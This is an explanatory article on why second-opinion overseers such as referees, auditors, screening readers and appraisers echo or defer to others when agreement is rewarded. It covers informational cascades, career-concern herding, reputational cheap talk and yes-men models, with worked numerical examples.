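# Herding and deference among overseers who are paid for agreement

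## What an overseer is for, and how agreement comes to be paid

Many decisions rest on a second opinion. Journal editors send manuscripts to referees, screening clinics have two people read the same mammogram, and shareholders rely on an outside auditor to check the managers' accounts. These arrangements work if the second person looks at the case and reports what they find. Often, however, that person also stands to gain by agreeing, and economists have used models, experiments and professional records to study how this affects the second opinion.

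The analysis involves three parties. The principal is the person or body that must make a decision and relies on reports from others. The primary agent is the one whose work, verdict or advice comes first. The overseer is anyone the principal asks for a second judgment on it. This can be a reviewer, an auditor, a company director, a juror or an AI model acting as a judge.

An overseer is useful because of a private signal, meaning evidence that only the overseer can see, such as the shadow a radiologist notices on a scan. Private signals are imperfect, and an overseer who reports them faithfully will sometimes contradict the primary agent. Such disagreement is independent dissent, as opposed to disagreement for show. An echo is a report that repeats someone else's verdict regardless of the overseer's own signal. An overseer who examines the case and honestly reaches the same view has not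 echoed anyone, although the two reports look the same.

### What an echo costs

Suppose the primary agent gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong, and an overseer who judges independently catches 80% of those errors. The overseer catches eight errors and misses two. Now suppose the same overseer echoes the primary agent in half of all cases, chosen without regard to their content. The overseer then catches only four errors and misses six. The table gives the results per 100 cases and assumes, for simplicity, that the overseer never objects to correct work.

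| Overseer's behaviour | Errors caught | Errors that slip through | Cases in which the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges independently | 8 | 2 | 92 |
| Echoes half the time | 4 | 6 | 96 |
| Always echoes | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Undetected errors triple from the top row to the middle row, while recorded agreement rises. A principal who measures quality by agreement will therefore think that quality has improved.

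The general arithmetic of second checks comes from *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985). In its model, an organisation chooses among good and bad projects, and its members can tell each other only whether they judge a project good or bad. If each of two people approves a bad project with probability *p*, and both must approve, the project passes with probability *p*², provided the second judgment does not depend on the first. With *p* at 20%, a single reviewer lets through one bad project in five, and two reviewers let through one in 25. If the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's judgment half the time, 12% of bad projects pass instead of 4%. Requiring two approvals also means rejecting more good projects.

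Sah and Stiglitz also showed that a second review is worth having only if the organisation would reject a project on which the two reviewers split. If one approval is enough for the project to go ahead, the second review changes nothing. The overseer is therefore useful only in cases of disagreement, which disappear if the overseer just repeats the first reviewer's view. People in their model make mistakes, but the model leaves out incentives, so they have no reason to hide what they think.

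*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured how much an independent second look adds to breast cancer screening. It covered 99,013 mammograms, and the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict. The first readers alone found 616 cancers. The second readers called back another 612 women for further tests, and 82 of them had cancer. The downside of dissent here was that the other 530 women were recalled unnecessarily.

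### How agreement gets paid

Agreement pay is any reward, in money, career or reputation, that rises when an overseer's report matches someone else's. It takes four common forms, and an overseer may face several at once.

Overseers are paid for agreement most directly when the party being checked pays their fee. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with those of independent technical agencies, which measured the same pollutants at the same places. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably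 less likely to attract the regulator's attention. Under the written rules, an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose certification, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

A boss's appraisal rewards agreement less openly. Suppose a manager asks a junior engineer to comment on the manager's own design, and the engineer knows that the same manager will write their annual appraisal. Even without a threat, the engineer has a reason to agree, because the manager will certainly notice an objection but may be unable to tell whether it is sound.

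Reputation among peers matters when colleagues decide who gets invited back. A scientist on a grant panel whose scores are repeatedly far from everyone else's may come to look careless or difficult, even if the scores are right, because it can take years to find out which proposals deserved the money. The wish to seem able or unbiased to the people who control one's future work is called career concerns. It can produce reputational herding, in which people echo others to look competent.

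Finally, an overseer may receive a bonus for matching the majority. A website that needs labels for photographs may pay each worker only for choosing the same label as most others. The incentive can also be a penalty. In figure skating, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Edge*, the International Skating Union uses an algorithm that flags judges whose scores fall outside a "corridor" around the average of the rest of the panel. The union can warn and penalise judges for mistakes. *Outlier Aversion in Evaluating Performance* (Lee, 2004) found significant evidence that skating judges avoid outlying scores. Such a system gives a judge who saw something the others missed a reason to keep it out of the score.

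### Following others with no pay for agreement

People who want only to be right, and who gain nothing by agreeing, can also end up repeating each other, so repetition is not always a sign of bad incentives. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, explains why.

Take 600 proposals, half of them good and half bad, and a reviewer whose private signal is right two times in three. Of the 300 good proposals, 200 will produce a favourable signal. Of the 300 bad ones, 100 will produce a favourable signal by mistake. A reviewer with a favourable signal is therefore looking at one of 300 proposals, of which 200 are good, and the probability that this one is good is 200/300, or two in three. In symbols:

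P(good | favourable) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

Odds make it easier to add further signals. Before any evidence, the odds are 1 to 1. Each favourable signal doubles them and each unfavourable one halves them, so one of each cancel out.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) used this logic to explain why people copy each other. In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has one private signal and can see what earlier people did, but not their signals. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and Welch, 2021) illustrates this model with three people called Ann, Bob and Carol.

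Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it contradicts hers, the two cancel out, and the survey assumes that he then follows his own. Either way, Bob's choice also reveals his signal. Carol comes third. Suppose that Ann and Bob both adopted. Their two favourable signals put the odds at 4 to 1. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, it halves the odds to 2 to 1, but adopting is still the better bet, so she adopts. She would have adopted with a favourable signal too, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person is in Carol's position and does the same, as does everyone after. This is an informational cascade, a sequence in which people rationally ignore their own signals because earlier choices outweigh them.

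Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. If signals are right two times in three, Ann and Bob receive matching signals in five cases out of nine, and Carol is then in a cascade. If their signals differ, the count returns to zero and the next pair has the same chance of starting one. By the survey's formula, a cascade is correct with probability *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the probability that a signal is right. That is 80% here, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong choice, however many people are in the queue. In the 1992 version, Bob tosses a coin when the signals cancel out. His choice then reveals less, and the share of correct cascades falls to about 71%, hardly better than the 67% Ann manages alone. If 101 people showed their signals openly, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

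Banerjee illustrates the loss with two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion gives restaurant A a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 people, 99 have a private signal that favours B, but the one whose signal favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's signal and the first person's choice cancel out, so the second person follows general opinion and also goes to A. So does everyone else. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would the rest. People do themselves no harm by ignoring their own signal, but they deprive everyone behind them of the information. Banerjee calls this harm to others a "herd externality". Because of it, people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

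Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example close to the overseer's position, in which a referee learns that another journal has already rejected the manuscript. Since no referee can judge quality perfectly, the earlier rejection should carry some weight, and it makes the referee more likely to reject. A third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason to agree. An editor who later counts three negative reports may therefore have independent evidence from only one or two people.

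These models serve as the baseline because people in them copy each other without being paid to agree. Any effect of paying for agreement is in addition to that copying. Everyone in the models keeps the full benefit of choosing correctly and places no value on conformity for its own sake. Banerjee contrasts this with an earlier model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which agents earn rewards for convincing a principal that they are right.

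The baseline applies to varying degrees outside the model. A cascade rests on very little evidence, so a little evidence can break it. In the example above, making one unfavourable signal public lowers the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next person with an unfavourable signal of their own has reason to act on it again, even after 100 adoptions. Cascades also depend partly on the yes-or-no format. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the 2021 survey that if people can pick any point on a continuous scale, their choices usually shift with their signals, and later people can infer the signals from the choices. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, consider it too extreme to conclude that cascades block information for ever, since people differ, outcomes become known, and someone occasionally has very strong evidence. They regard a milder result as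 robust, namely that groups learn more slowly than they could and may stay with a poor choice for a long time. Laboratory experiments have also produced cascades.

Professionals at work show a similar pull toward agreement. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 1.1 million women screened in England, where some second readers could see the first reader's verdict and others could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they could not see the verdict and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, seeing the verdict made practically no difference. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because the first reader clears about 95% of women, so one more all-clear adds little information. Nothing in the set-up rewarded second readers for agreeing,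 although disagreeing sent the case to arbitration and so made work for colleagues. The study did not randomly assign readers to the two conditions, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between screening centres.

### Why agreement is hard to read

When an overseer agrees, the principal would like to know why. The overseer may have found the primary agent's verdict convincing, may have had a reason to please someone, or may not have looked. Hirshleifer and Teoh list several sources of similar behaviour, including learning from others, penalties for deviants and concern for reputation. They distinguish these from cases where people act alike only because the same outside facts influence each of them separately, as when two competent reviewers both approve an obviously sound proposal.

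The agreement rate does not distinguish these cases. The overseer who echoed half the time agreed with the primary agent in 96 cases out of 100 and let six errors through. Now suppose the primary agent errs in 5% of cases and the overseer checks every case, again catching 80% of the errors. The overseer then objects in four cases out of 100, so the two still agree in 96, but only one error gets through.

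In Gujarat, plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and both auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000. For most plants, this was less than the cost of visiting three times, taking the samples and having a certified laboratory analyse them. Some auditors therefore probably took no readings at all, rather than taking bad ones and suppressing them.

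Screening records from the north-east of Scotland are ambiguous in a different way. Second readers there could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more often when the first reader had more experience than they did. The data fit both sensible deference to the better signal and reluctance to contradict a senior colleague. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of readers ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but had no significant association with the number of cancers found. This does not prove that echoing the first reader was harmless, since the figures for many pairs were noisy and the study did not count cancers that surfaced between screening rounds.

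A principal needs evidence beyond the two matching reports to tell the explanations apart. Duflo and colleagues had a separate measurement of the pollution, and Cooper and colleagues had a group of overseers who could not see the answer they were supposed to check.

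## Theory: echoing in order to look able

In a cascade, people copy because the copied choice is probably right. An overseer with career concerns has a separate reason to echo, which is to look able. The theory of this motive begins with *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999), which dates from the early 1980s. In its model, nobody, including the manager, knows at first how talented the manager is. Employers learn about talent from results and set a manager's wage equal to the output they expect, so current performance affects future wages even though no contract links the two.

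The economist Eugene Fama had argued that concern for reputation would make managers behave well without formal incentives. Holmstrom found this true only under narrow conditions. In the simplest version of his model, managers work hardest early on, when each result changes employers' opinions most, and work less hard as their talent becomes known.

Career concerns can also distort a manager's judgement. Suppose that half of all managers have talent, and that a project succeeds with probability *s* if its manager has talent and one half otherwise. Managers know *s* but not their own talent, and the firm gains on average whenever *s* is above one half. If employers assume that managers go ahead with every worthwhile project, a success raises a manager's estimated chance of having talent from 0.50 to 0.60, and a failure lowers it to 0.33. When *s* is barely above one half, success and failure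 are about equally likely, so going ahead leads to an average estimate of 0.47. Turning the project down leaves the estimate at 0.50, so the manager turns it down. Once employers expect managers to propose only strong projects, a failure lowers the estimate even further, and managers reject more projects. In Holmstrom's example, the only equilibrium is no investment at all, even though the manager has no particular dislike of risk.

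An overseer who contradicts the primary agent faces a similar test, because events may later show who was right.

### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, applied career concerns to people who decide one after another. They concluded that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore substantive private information, which is wasteful for society but sensible for the managers.

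1. An investment will turn out to be either profitable or unprofitable. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and the later one sees what the earlier one did. The earlier manager corresponds to the primary agent and the later one to the overseer.
2. Each manager is either able or less able, and neither knows which.
3. Each receives a private signal, good or bad. An able manager's signal carries information about the investment, while a less able manager's signal is noise.
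4. Two able managers tend to receive the same signal, including when it is wrong. Less able managers' errors are unrelated to anyone else's.
5. Employers see both decisions and the eventual profit, then revise their estimate of each manager's ability. The managers care only about this estimate.

The fourth step produces the echo. If able people read the same evidence, an unforeseeable event will mislead them all, so both managers can make the same error and still be able. An error that only one of them makes damages that manager's reputation much more.

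In a simple example, profitable and unprofitable investments are equally common, and half of all managers are able. Able managers are right 80% of the time and less able ones 50%, and two able managers always see the same signal. The table gives the probability that the overseer is able, as estimated by employers who assume that both managers followed their own signals.

| Overseer's decision | Overseer proves right | Overseer proves wrong |
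|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the primary agent | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Disagrees with the primary agent | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Now suppose the overseer's signal contradicts the primary agent's decision. The two signals cancel out, so the overseer thinks each is equally likely to be right. Agreeing then yields an expected reputation of 0.56, the average of the top row, and disagreeing yields 0.33, so the overseer echoes the primary agent. John Maynard Keynes had described the same pressure on professional investors. Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* quotes him as writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

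### Echoing without shared errors

In a 2000 comment that shares the original paper's title, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that Scharfstein and Stein's result does not depend on able managers making the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein had thought that it did.

Suppose that all errors are unrelated, including those of able managers. The overseer's reputation then depends only on whether the overseer was right, and is about 0.62 if right and 0.29 if wrong. An overseer with a contrary signal is equally likely to be right by agreeing or disagreeing, so both give an expected reputation of 0.45. The overseer therefore has no reason to echo, but any link between able managers' errors would provide one.

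However, this tie exists only because profitable and unprofitable investments are equally common. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that a signal alone tells managers nothing about their own ability. In the symmetric case, this requires a prior of exactly one half. If the prior leans even slightly towards profit and the primary agent invests, an overseer with a contrary signal still thinks profit more likely and does better by agreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the original assumption degenerate for this reason. They also give an example with a prior of one half and unrelated errors in which a third, uninformative signal is enough to produce echoing.

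Shared errors do matter in some settings. If two managers judge unrelated investments, one manager's choice contains no information about the other's investment, so only a link between their errors could lead one to follow the other. Ottaviani and Sørensen see no clear reason for errors to be linked across unrelated decisions.

### A worked example

A primary agent and an overseer must each say whether the truth is A or B. Before either speaks, the probability of A is 0.6. Each receives a signal about which it is. An able person's signal is right 80% of the time and a less able person's 50%. Each type is equally likely, so a signal is right 65% of the time on average. Nobody knows their own type, and the two people's errors are independent. An evaluator, who decides on their future work, will eventually learn the truth and compare it with what each of them said.

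The primary agent speaks first. A signal for A raises the probability of A to 0.74, and a signal for B lowers it to 0.45. Either way, the signal determines which answer is more likely, so honesty is also the best way to look able. The calculation for A is:

P(A | primary agent says A) = (0.6 × 0.65) / (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35) = 0.74

Suppose the primary agent says A, and the overseer then receives a signal for B. The two signals are equally reliable and cancel out, which returns the overseer's belief in A to 0.60. If the evaluator takes the overseer at their word, the estimated probability that the overseer is able will be:

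- 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65 = 0.615 if the overseer proves right
- 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.35 = 0.286 if the overseer proves wrong

The overseer does not yet know which it will be, and weighs the two figures by their belief:

- saying A gives 0.60 × 0.615 + 0.40 × 0.286 = 0.48
- saying B gives 0.40 × 0.615 + 0.60 × 0.286 = 0.42

The overseer therefore says A. An overseer with a signal for A would say the same, so the report contains no information.

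*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives the general condition for honest reporting. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for messages that take no money or effort to send. Ability is measured from 0, a coin toss, to 1, a signal that is always right, and its average is *τ*. When people do not know their own ability and signals are either for or against, honest reporting is possible only if the belief before the signal arrives lies between (1 − *τ*)/2 and (1 + *τ*)/2. An able person in the example scores 0.6 and a less able one 0, so *τ* is 0.3 and the range runs from 0.35 to 0.65. The primary agent starts inside the range, at 0.60, but once it has said A, the overseer starts outside it, at 0.74. If the primary agent had said B, the overseer would have started at 0.45 and could have been honest. In this example, the overseer echoes the primary agent only when the primary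 agent confirms what everyone already thought.

The overseer gains nothing on average from echoing. An evaluator who understands this ignores the report and leaves the estimate at 0.50. Honest reporting would also have averaged 0.50, because a signal for A would have raised the estimate to 0.56 and a signal for B would have lowered it to 0.42. But an overseer who has already seen the signal for B would rather say A, so overseers will not keep reporting honestly.

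### What the principal loses

Suppose the principal gains 3 units by acting when A is true and loses 7 by acting when A is false, so it should act only if the probability of A is above 0.70. With an echoing overseer, the probability is 0.74 and the principal acts. An honest objection would have lowered the probability to 0.60, and the principal would not have acted. The table shows the results over 2,000 cases. The primary agent says A in 1,060 of them, and the principal does not act in the others.

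| Overseer's behaviour | Times the principal acts | A is true | A is false | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes | 1,060 | 780 | 280 | 380 |
| Reports honestly | 605 | 507 | 98 | 835 |

The echoing overseer adds nothing, since the principal would also gain 380 without an overseer. Honest reporting more than doubles the gain through 455 objections, of which 273, or 60%, would be mistaken. These objections are still worth making because a wrong action harms the principal so much. An evaluator who only counts how often the overseer was right would mark the overseer down for them.

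An overseer with no career at stake might also say A if the question were only which answer is more likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that cascades and reputational herding lead to the same behaviour in simple cases like that, where the gains and losses from acting are equal. Here they are unequal, and an overseer who shared the principal's gains and losses would object at 0.60.

Career concerns can even reduce herding. Suppose that good and bad investments are equally common, investors' errors are unrelated and a good investment gains more than a bad one loses. People investing their own money will then follow a predecessor who invested, regardless of their own signals. Managers who care only about reputation have no reason to follow and can reveal their signals, which gives later decision makers more information.

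### Direction without strength

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, studied whether an expert, here the overseer, could solve the problem by saying how strong the signal is, for example "I lean towards B, but only slightly". They found that at most two messages get through, so the expert can communicate which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

In their model, a signal is a number between −1 and +1. Its sign gives the direction and its size the strength. Better experts are more likely to receive an informative signal. If the evaluator takes a reported signal *m* literally, the change in the expert's reputation is proportional to

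*mx* / (1 + *mxτ*)

where *x* is the truth, here either +1 or −1, and *τ* is again average ability. The expert gains if *m* and *x* have the same sign and loses if they differ.

With an even prior and a *τ* of 0.5, the strongest possible signal, +1, makes the expert 75% sure that the truth is +1. Reporting this signal honestly gains 0.67 units if it proves right and loses 2 if it proves wrong, for an expected gain of zero. Reporting a signal half as strong gains 0.40 or loses 0.67, for an expected gain of 0.13. The expert therefore understates the signal, because an extreme report that proves wrong looks like the product of noise.

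A sensible evaluator expects this and adjusts, but the adjustment does not restore the missing detail. Suppose that experts could choose between a mild and a strong message in favour of +1. Wherever the border between the two lies, an expert on it would strictly prefer the mild message, so there can be only one message on each side.

Even these two messages are credible only when the prior is nearly even. With a *τ* of 0.5 and only two states, the prior must lie between about 0.493 and 0.507. If signals came in only one strength, the range would be 0.25 to 0.75. With signals of varying strength, no expert can say anything credible when the prior is below one third or above two thirds, however good their reputation. Under these assumptions, the primary agent in the worked example could not have spoken credibly either.

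These limits depend on the kind of signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen constructed a case with three credible messages by assuming that noise produces extreme signals more often. They also note that if signals are normally distributed, and can therefore be arbitrarily strong, an equilibrium with two messages exists for any prior. The two-message limit still holds if experts also care about the quality of the principal's decision, as long as they give enough weight to reputation.

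Ottaviani and Sørensen proved a weaker but much more general result in *Reputational cheap talk*. When signals vary continuously, complete honesty is impossible for almost every combination of prior belief and career reward. One exception is when every possible state is equally likely beforehand, so the expert has no expected answer to lean towards. Another is when the signal is either exactly right or pure noise. The expert may as well report the signal then, because any other answer would have no chance of being exactly right.

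### Experts who speak in turn

*Professional advice* also covers experts who give their opinions publicly, one after another. Suppose the prior is even and two experts have the same reputation (*τ* = 0.5) and unrelated errors. The first expert can credibly give a direction. If that expert favours +1, everyone's belief in +1 rises to 0.625. This is far outside the narrow range of beliefs in which the second expert could be credible, so the second expert repeats the first's verdict regardless of their own signal.

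In longer sequences, more than one expert can report informatively before echoing begins. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if each credible report conveys at least some minimum amount of information, only a finite number of experts will report informatively, and everyone after them echoes. The group stops learning while still uncertain, and may have settled on the wrong answer.

The result resembles a cascade but is harder to prevent. A continuous scale usually prevents cascades, but experts who care about their reputations choose to send only two messages even when given one, so a more detailed form would not necessarily produce more detailed reports. The argument assumes that the evaluator sees who said what, which would not be true if the advice were secret.

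### When overseers know their own ability

Other models predict anti-herding, in which overseers exaggerate their disagreement to look able. Whether overseers echo or contradict others depends largely on what they know about their own ability.

Suppose that the overseers in the worked example know whether they are able. The primary agent has said A, and belief in A is 0.74. An able overseer who sees a signal for B lowers their belief in A to 0.41 and so thinks B more likely. A less able overseer knows that their signal is noise and stays at 0.74. If everyone named the answer they thought more likely, only able overseers would say B. Saying B would then prove ability, even if B turned out to be false, so less able overseers would start saying it too.

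In equilibrium, able overseers follow their signals, while less able ones say B a third of the time. At that rate, the gain from looking independent balances the risk of being wrong. Almost half of all objections now come from overseers who have no information and think A nearly three times as likely as B, but object in order to look able. The principal still benefits, because the other objections come from able overseers following their signals. An objection lowers the probability of A from 0.74 to 0.57, so the principal does not act.

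Brett Trueman introduced this assumption in a 1994 paper on stock analysts, *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if people know their own ability perfectly and their errors are unrelated, it is never inevitable that everyone echoes the prior, however strong it is, because the ablest are always confident enough to contradict it.

Most people know something about their own ability without being certain. Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier studied this intermediate case in 1999, and Ottaviani and Sørensen extended their analysis. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, half of all overseers are able, and able ones are right 80% of the time. Some overseers have had private encouragement, such as a good record that outsiders cannot see. If errors are unrelated, echoing stops once encouraged overseers have at least a 55% chance of being able.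 If able people always see the same signal, the threshold rises to 67%, because two overseers who disagree cannot both be able. People learn about their ability from experience, so these models suggest that newcomers will echo more than veterans.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the direction of the distortion also depends on how the evaluator interprets a report. If the evaluator thinks experts are reporting their raw evidence, experts shade their reports towards the expected answer, even when they know their own ability. In some versions of the model, abler experts do this less. If the evaluator thinks experts are reporting their considered opinion, experts exaggerate. Able experts trust their evidence more and so tend to hold more extreme opinions, which makes an extreme opinion look like a sign of ability.

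Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole made a related argument in *Impetuous youngsters and jaded oldtimers* (1996). In their model, the expert makes the decision personally and the evaluator never learns whether it was right. The evaluator can therefore judge ability only from the decision, and exaggeration persists in equilibrium. Evaluators can still work out what the expert believed, because the expert shares in the losses from an exaggerated decision. The young overreact in this model, whereas the argument from self-knowledge would lead one to expect boldness from veterans.

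### Rivals and rare talent

An overseer may also need to look better than the primary agent, for example when both want the same promotion. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is able. If the extra value of being the only able expert is large enough, the overseer always opposes the primary agent. Otherwise, the overseer may herd.

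The earlier case in which able managers share their errors shows how this can happen. Suppose the overseer cares only about the estimated probability that the overseer is able and the primary agent is not. If employers take both reports at face value, an overseer whose signal contradicts the primary agent's expects a probability of 0.33 from disagreeing and 0.19 from agreeing. Even when the signals match, the overseer expects 0.24 from disagreeing and 0.20 from agreeing. The overseer therefore disagrees whatever the signal, so the report is as uninformative as one that always agrees.

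Rivalry alone does not produce this result. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that experts who report at the same time behave exactly as they would without rivals if their errors are unrelated and rewards depend on how able each expert really is. Each expert's report then affects only the estimate of their own ability, so it cannot make a rival look worse. Rivalry can matter when errors are linked, or when the whole reward goes to whoever has the highest estimated ability.

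Unequal reputations can also give an expert a reason to misreport. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, study two experts whom a principal compares with each other. Both can report honestly if they start with equal reputations, but an expert who starts ahead may misreport on purpose, so that the principal learns less from the comparison and the expert keeps the lead. That expert may even contradict both their own signal and the other expert's decision. A principal who puts a prestigious overseer in competition with a little-known primary agent could therefore receive objections that carry no information about the case.

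When overseers do not know their own ability, rare talent encourages echoing. If only one person in ten were able in the worked example, the range of beliefs that allows honesty would shrink from 0.35–0.65 to 0.47–0.53, and the primary agent would repeat the prior too. But rare talent may also raise the reward for being the only able person, which encourages opposition.

Levy (2000), in *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, found that decision makers who care about their reputations may contradict their advisers too often, even without a tournament or other competition. Some of them prefer not to consult anyone, even when advice is free. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, adds that they contradict the prior too much. Advisers expect this and adjust their recommendations, even if they care only about the outcome. A primary agent who expects an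 overseer to object for show may therefore stop giving an honest first opinion.

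## Theory: yes men and pandering to the listener

The overseers in the last section wanted to look competent, and an evaluator usually found out eventually who had been right. Often, though, nobody finds out who was right. A manager who asks an engineer how thick a part should be may never learn whether a thinner one would have held. The manager can then judge the engineer's answer only by comparing it with their own estimate.

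Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm needs to make them work but can evaluate them only subjectively. This holds even if the supervisor does not enjoy flattery.

The boss in this setting is the principal, and wants to know some number, such as the best thickness. The overseer can work to obtain a private signal of it, and the boss also has a rough estimate. Since the firm cannot see the truth, it pays more for reports that are closer to the boss's estimate. This rewards effort, because an overseer who has studied the problem will tend to report a number nearer the truth, and therefore nearer the estimate of a boss who is also trying to get it right. But an overseer can also get closer to the boss's estimate by finding out what the boss thinks.

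### The arithmetic of a hint

Suppose the truth varies from case to case around an average of 0, with a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the average.) The overseer's signal is the truth plus an error, and the boss's estimate is the truth plus another error. The overseer also hears a hint of the boss's estimate, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, and the hint adds a third error. The three errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.

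Pay falls with the squared gap between the report and the boss's estimate, so the best-paid report is the overseer's best guess of that estimate. Let *a* be the weight on the signal and *b* the weight on the hint. The signal has a variance of 2, the hint has a variance of 3, and the covariance between them is 1, because they share only the truth. The boss's estimate has a covariance of 1 with the signal and 2 with the hint. The best weights therefore solve

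2*a* + *b* = 1
*a* + 3*b* = 2

which gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6. For the best estimate of the truth, the right-hand side of both equations is 1, and the weights are 0.4 and 0.2. The hint matters more for guessing the boss's estimate because it contains the boss's error as well as the truth.

The two sets of weights can even give results with opposite signs. If the signal is +2 and the hint is −1, the overseer's best estimate of the truth is +0.6, but the best-paid report is −0.2.

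The boss wants only the signal, because they already know their own estimate exactly and a blurred version of it adds nothing. With that estimate alone, the boss's average squared error is 0.50. Hearing the signal as well would reduce it to 0.33. The table compares four reports the overseer could make.

| Overseer's report | Average squared gap from the boss's estimate | Boss's average squared error after the report |
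|---|---|---|
| Best-paid report (0.2 × signal + 0.6 × hint) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Hint only (0.67 × hint) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Best estimate of the truth (0.4 × signal + 0.2 × hint) | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Signal only (0.5 × signal) | 1.50 | 0.33 |

A smaller gap means more pay, so an overseer who ignored the case and repeated the hint would earn more than one who gave an honest best estimate. The right-hand column also makes the yes man look better than it should, because its figures apply only if the boss knows how the overseer composed the report and can subtract the boss's own opinion from it. A boss who mistook the report for an independent view would count their own opinion twice.

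The hint also weakens the reason to work. Studying the case narrows the average squared gap from 2 to 1.5 without the hint, but only from 0.67 to 0.60 with it. To get the same effort, the boss would have to make pay seven and a half times as sensitive to the gap, which would also make a better hint worth more.

### Less pay, fewer hints or better contracts

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest, even though it then gets less effort. The example shows why weak incentives might help. An overseer who cares only about money uses the weights 0.2 and 0.6 however small the payment. One who cares equally about matching the boss and getting the answer right uses 0.3 and 0.4, and moves towards the honest weights as the payment shrinks.

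Prendergast also expected conformity to make decision-making more centralised. A boss has less to gain from consulting subordinates who mostly repeat the boss's own opinion.

Hiding the boss's estimate is a simpler remedy. Without a hint, the overseer reports half the signal, which is the best guess of both the boss's estimate and the truth, and the boss can double the report to recover the signal. Yet according to Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on Prendergast's model, most bosses who have yes men make their opinions clear and let subordinates compare notes. The post suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that they may have bosses of their own who take disagreement from below as a sign that the middle manager is incompetent. Such a manager gains by making sure subordinates know the expected answer, so hiding the estimate will appeal mainly to people at the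 top.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off itself. They showed that under specially designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The example suggests how this could work. The boss could ask for the signal and the hint separately, combine them using the weights 0.2 and 0.6, and pay according to how close the result came to the boss's own estimate. An honest overseer would then earn as much as a yes man. However, the boss would need to know exactly how accurate each source was, and the overseer could misstate both numbers without losing pay as long as the weighted sum stayed the same.

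Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of Yes Men"*, objected that firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. Competition may well remove firms that gain nothing from paying for flattery, but Prendergast's firm accepts some conformity because it needs its employees' effort, and its competitors face the same choice. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that competition within a firm can make conformity worse, by leading rival employees to make investment decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions.

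### Checking the supervisor

A supervisor who appraises a worker is an overseer too, and the firm may check the appraisal against its own information. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, studied what happens when the supervisor also likes or dislikes the worker. In their model, the firm fines the supervisor in proportion to the squared gap between the appraisal and the firm's own observation. The supervisor's report is then a best guess of that observation plus a bias:

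bias = (liking for the worker × effect of the appraisal on the worker's pay) / size of the fine

A heavier fine reduces the bias, but the supervisor still has to guess what the firm knows. Suppose that differences in talent and errors of observation contribute equally to what the supervisor sees, and that a worker seems ten points better than expected. The supervisor expects the firm's own observation to show only five of those points, and so reports five. The reports therefore understate the differences between good and poor workers, even when the supervisor has no favourites. Prendergast and Topel note that this compression arises whenever someone checks a report against another person's observation.

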